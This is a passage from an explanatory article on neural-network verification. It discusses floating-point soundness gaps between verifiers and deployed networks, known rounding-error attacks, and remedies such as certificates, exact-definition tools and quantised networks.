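In the example, a tool that submitted x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would get y = 2, which misses the condition by 0.00005. That tool and one that correctly returned UNSAT would both earn full points.

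Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It stops a tolerance on the inputs from turning an UNSAT query into a SAT one, and it avoids penalizing tools for small differences in how they run the network. However, the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline case could change category with another version of the software. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it is mathematically correct.

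### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect verifier with a perfect checker would prove something only about the mathematical network, not the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretically sound bounds, which contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, from practically sound bounds, which contain whatever the deployed program outputs. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

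Outward rounding doesn't guarantee that the verifier's range contains the deployed program's output. In Continental's example, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 before adding 2⁵³ gets a range containing only the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. A program that adds the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time outputs 2⁵³, which is outside that range. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, unless the deployed program uses it too.

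An attacker could exploit differences in arithmetic to build a network that behaves well in the verifier's mathematics but badly on the customer's hardware. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a network that contains this expression can behave differently in the two formats. Similar expressions can make a network's behavior depend on the order of addition.

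Continental reports a new bounding algorithm that accounts for different orders of addition, and a verifier that uses it. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes JET, a solver that applies sound interval arithmetic on graphics processors, after preliminary experiments found unsound results in several current verifiers.

Another option is to verify the program code that actually runs, including how it rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with general-purpose software verifiers on 912 benchmarks, allowing 15 minutes for each. Most of the answers were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. One tool, 2LS, returned "unknown" on 894 benchmarks. These tools can't yet replace network verifiers.

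*TorchLean* (2026) is designed to avoid having two versions of the network. The user defines the network once in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and both the running program and the verifier use that definition. Lean then checks the certificates for the bounds.

### Do these errors make the guarantees worthless?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, argue against trusting current verifiers. They constructed adversarial images that exploit rounding errors, and showed that an attacker who can also change a network's weights or structure can make the CROWN verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or cautiously.

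Rounding errors can undermine a "verified" answer even though they are usually tiny, because a proof is supposed to cover the worst case. An attacker can search for inputs where the errors matter, or build a network that magnifies them.

But the objection is much weaker when the developers trained the network themselves and the property holds by a wide margin. In the two-input network, y never exceeds 2 and the requirement is y ≤ 2.5. The program performs three additions, whose combined rounding error is less than one millionth in 32-bit arithmetic and less than 0.004 even in the 16-bit format. No order of addition could produce an error as large as the 0.5 margin. The requirement y ≤ 2, however, has no margin, so a proof of it gives little assurance about the program.

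Users can leave room for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter requirement, such as y ≤ 2.4, and separately bounding the rounding error of the deployed program. Errors can build up over more steps in large networks, so users need to calculate that bound rather than assume it is small. Searches for the largest safe ε need particular care because they push the margin towards zero. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another solution. These use whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order as long as they stay within its range.

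Certificates can expose bugs and rounding errors in Marabou's search. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time in the first tests, which seems a small slowdown for a safety-critical system. Having to give up DeepPoly is a bigger drawback, because some queries that Marabou could otherwise settle will time out. That may be acceptable for an aircraft network with a few hundred ReLUs, but for larger image networks a user often has to choose between a proof without a certificate and a certificate-producing run that times out.
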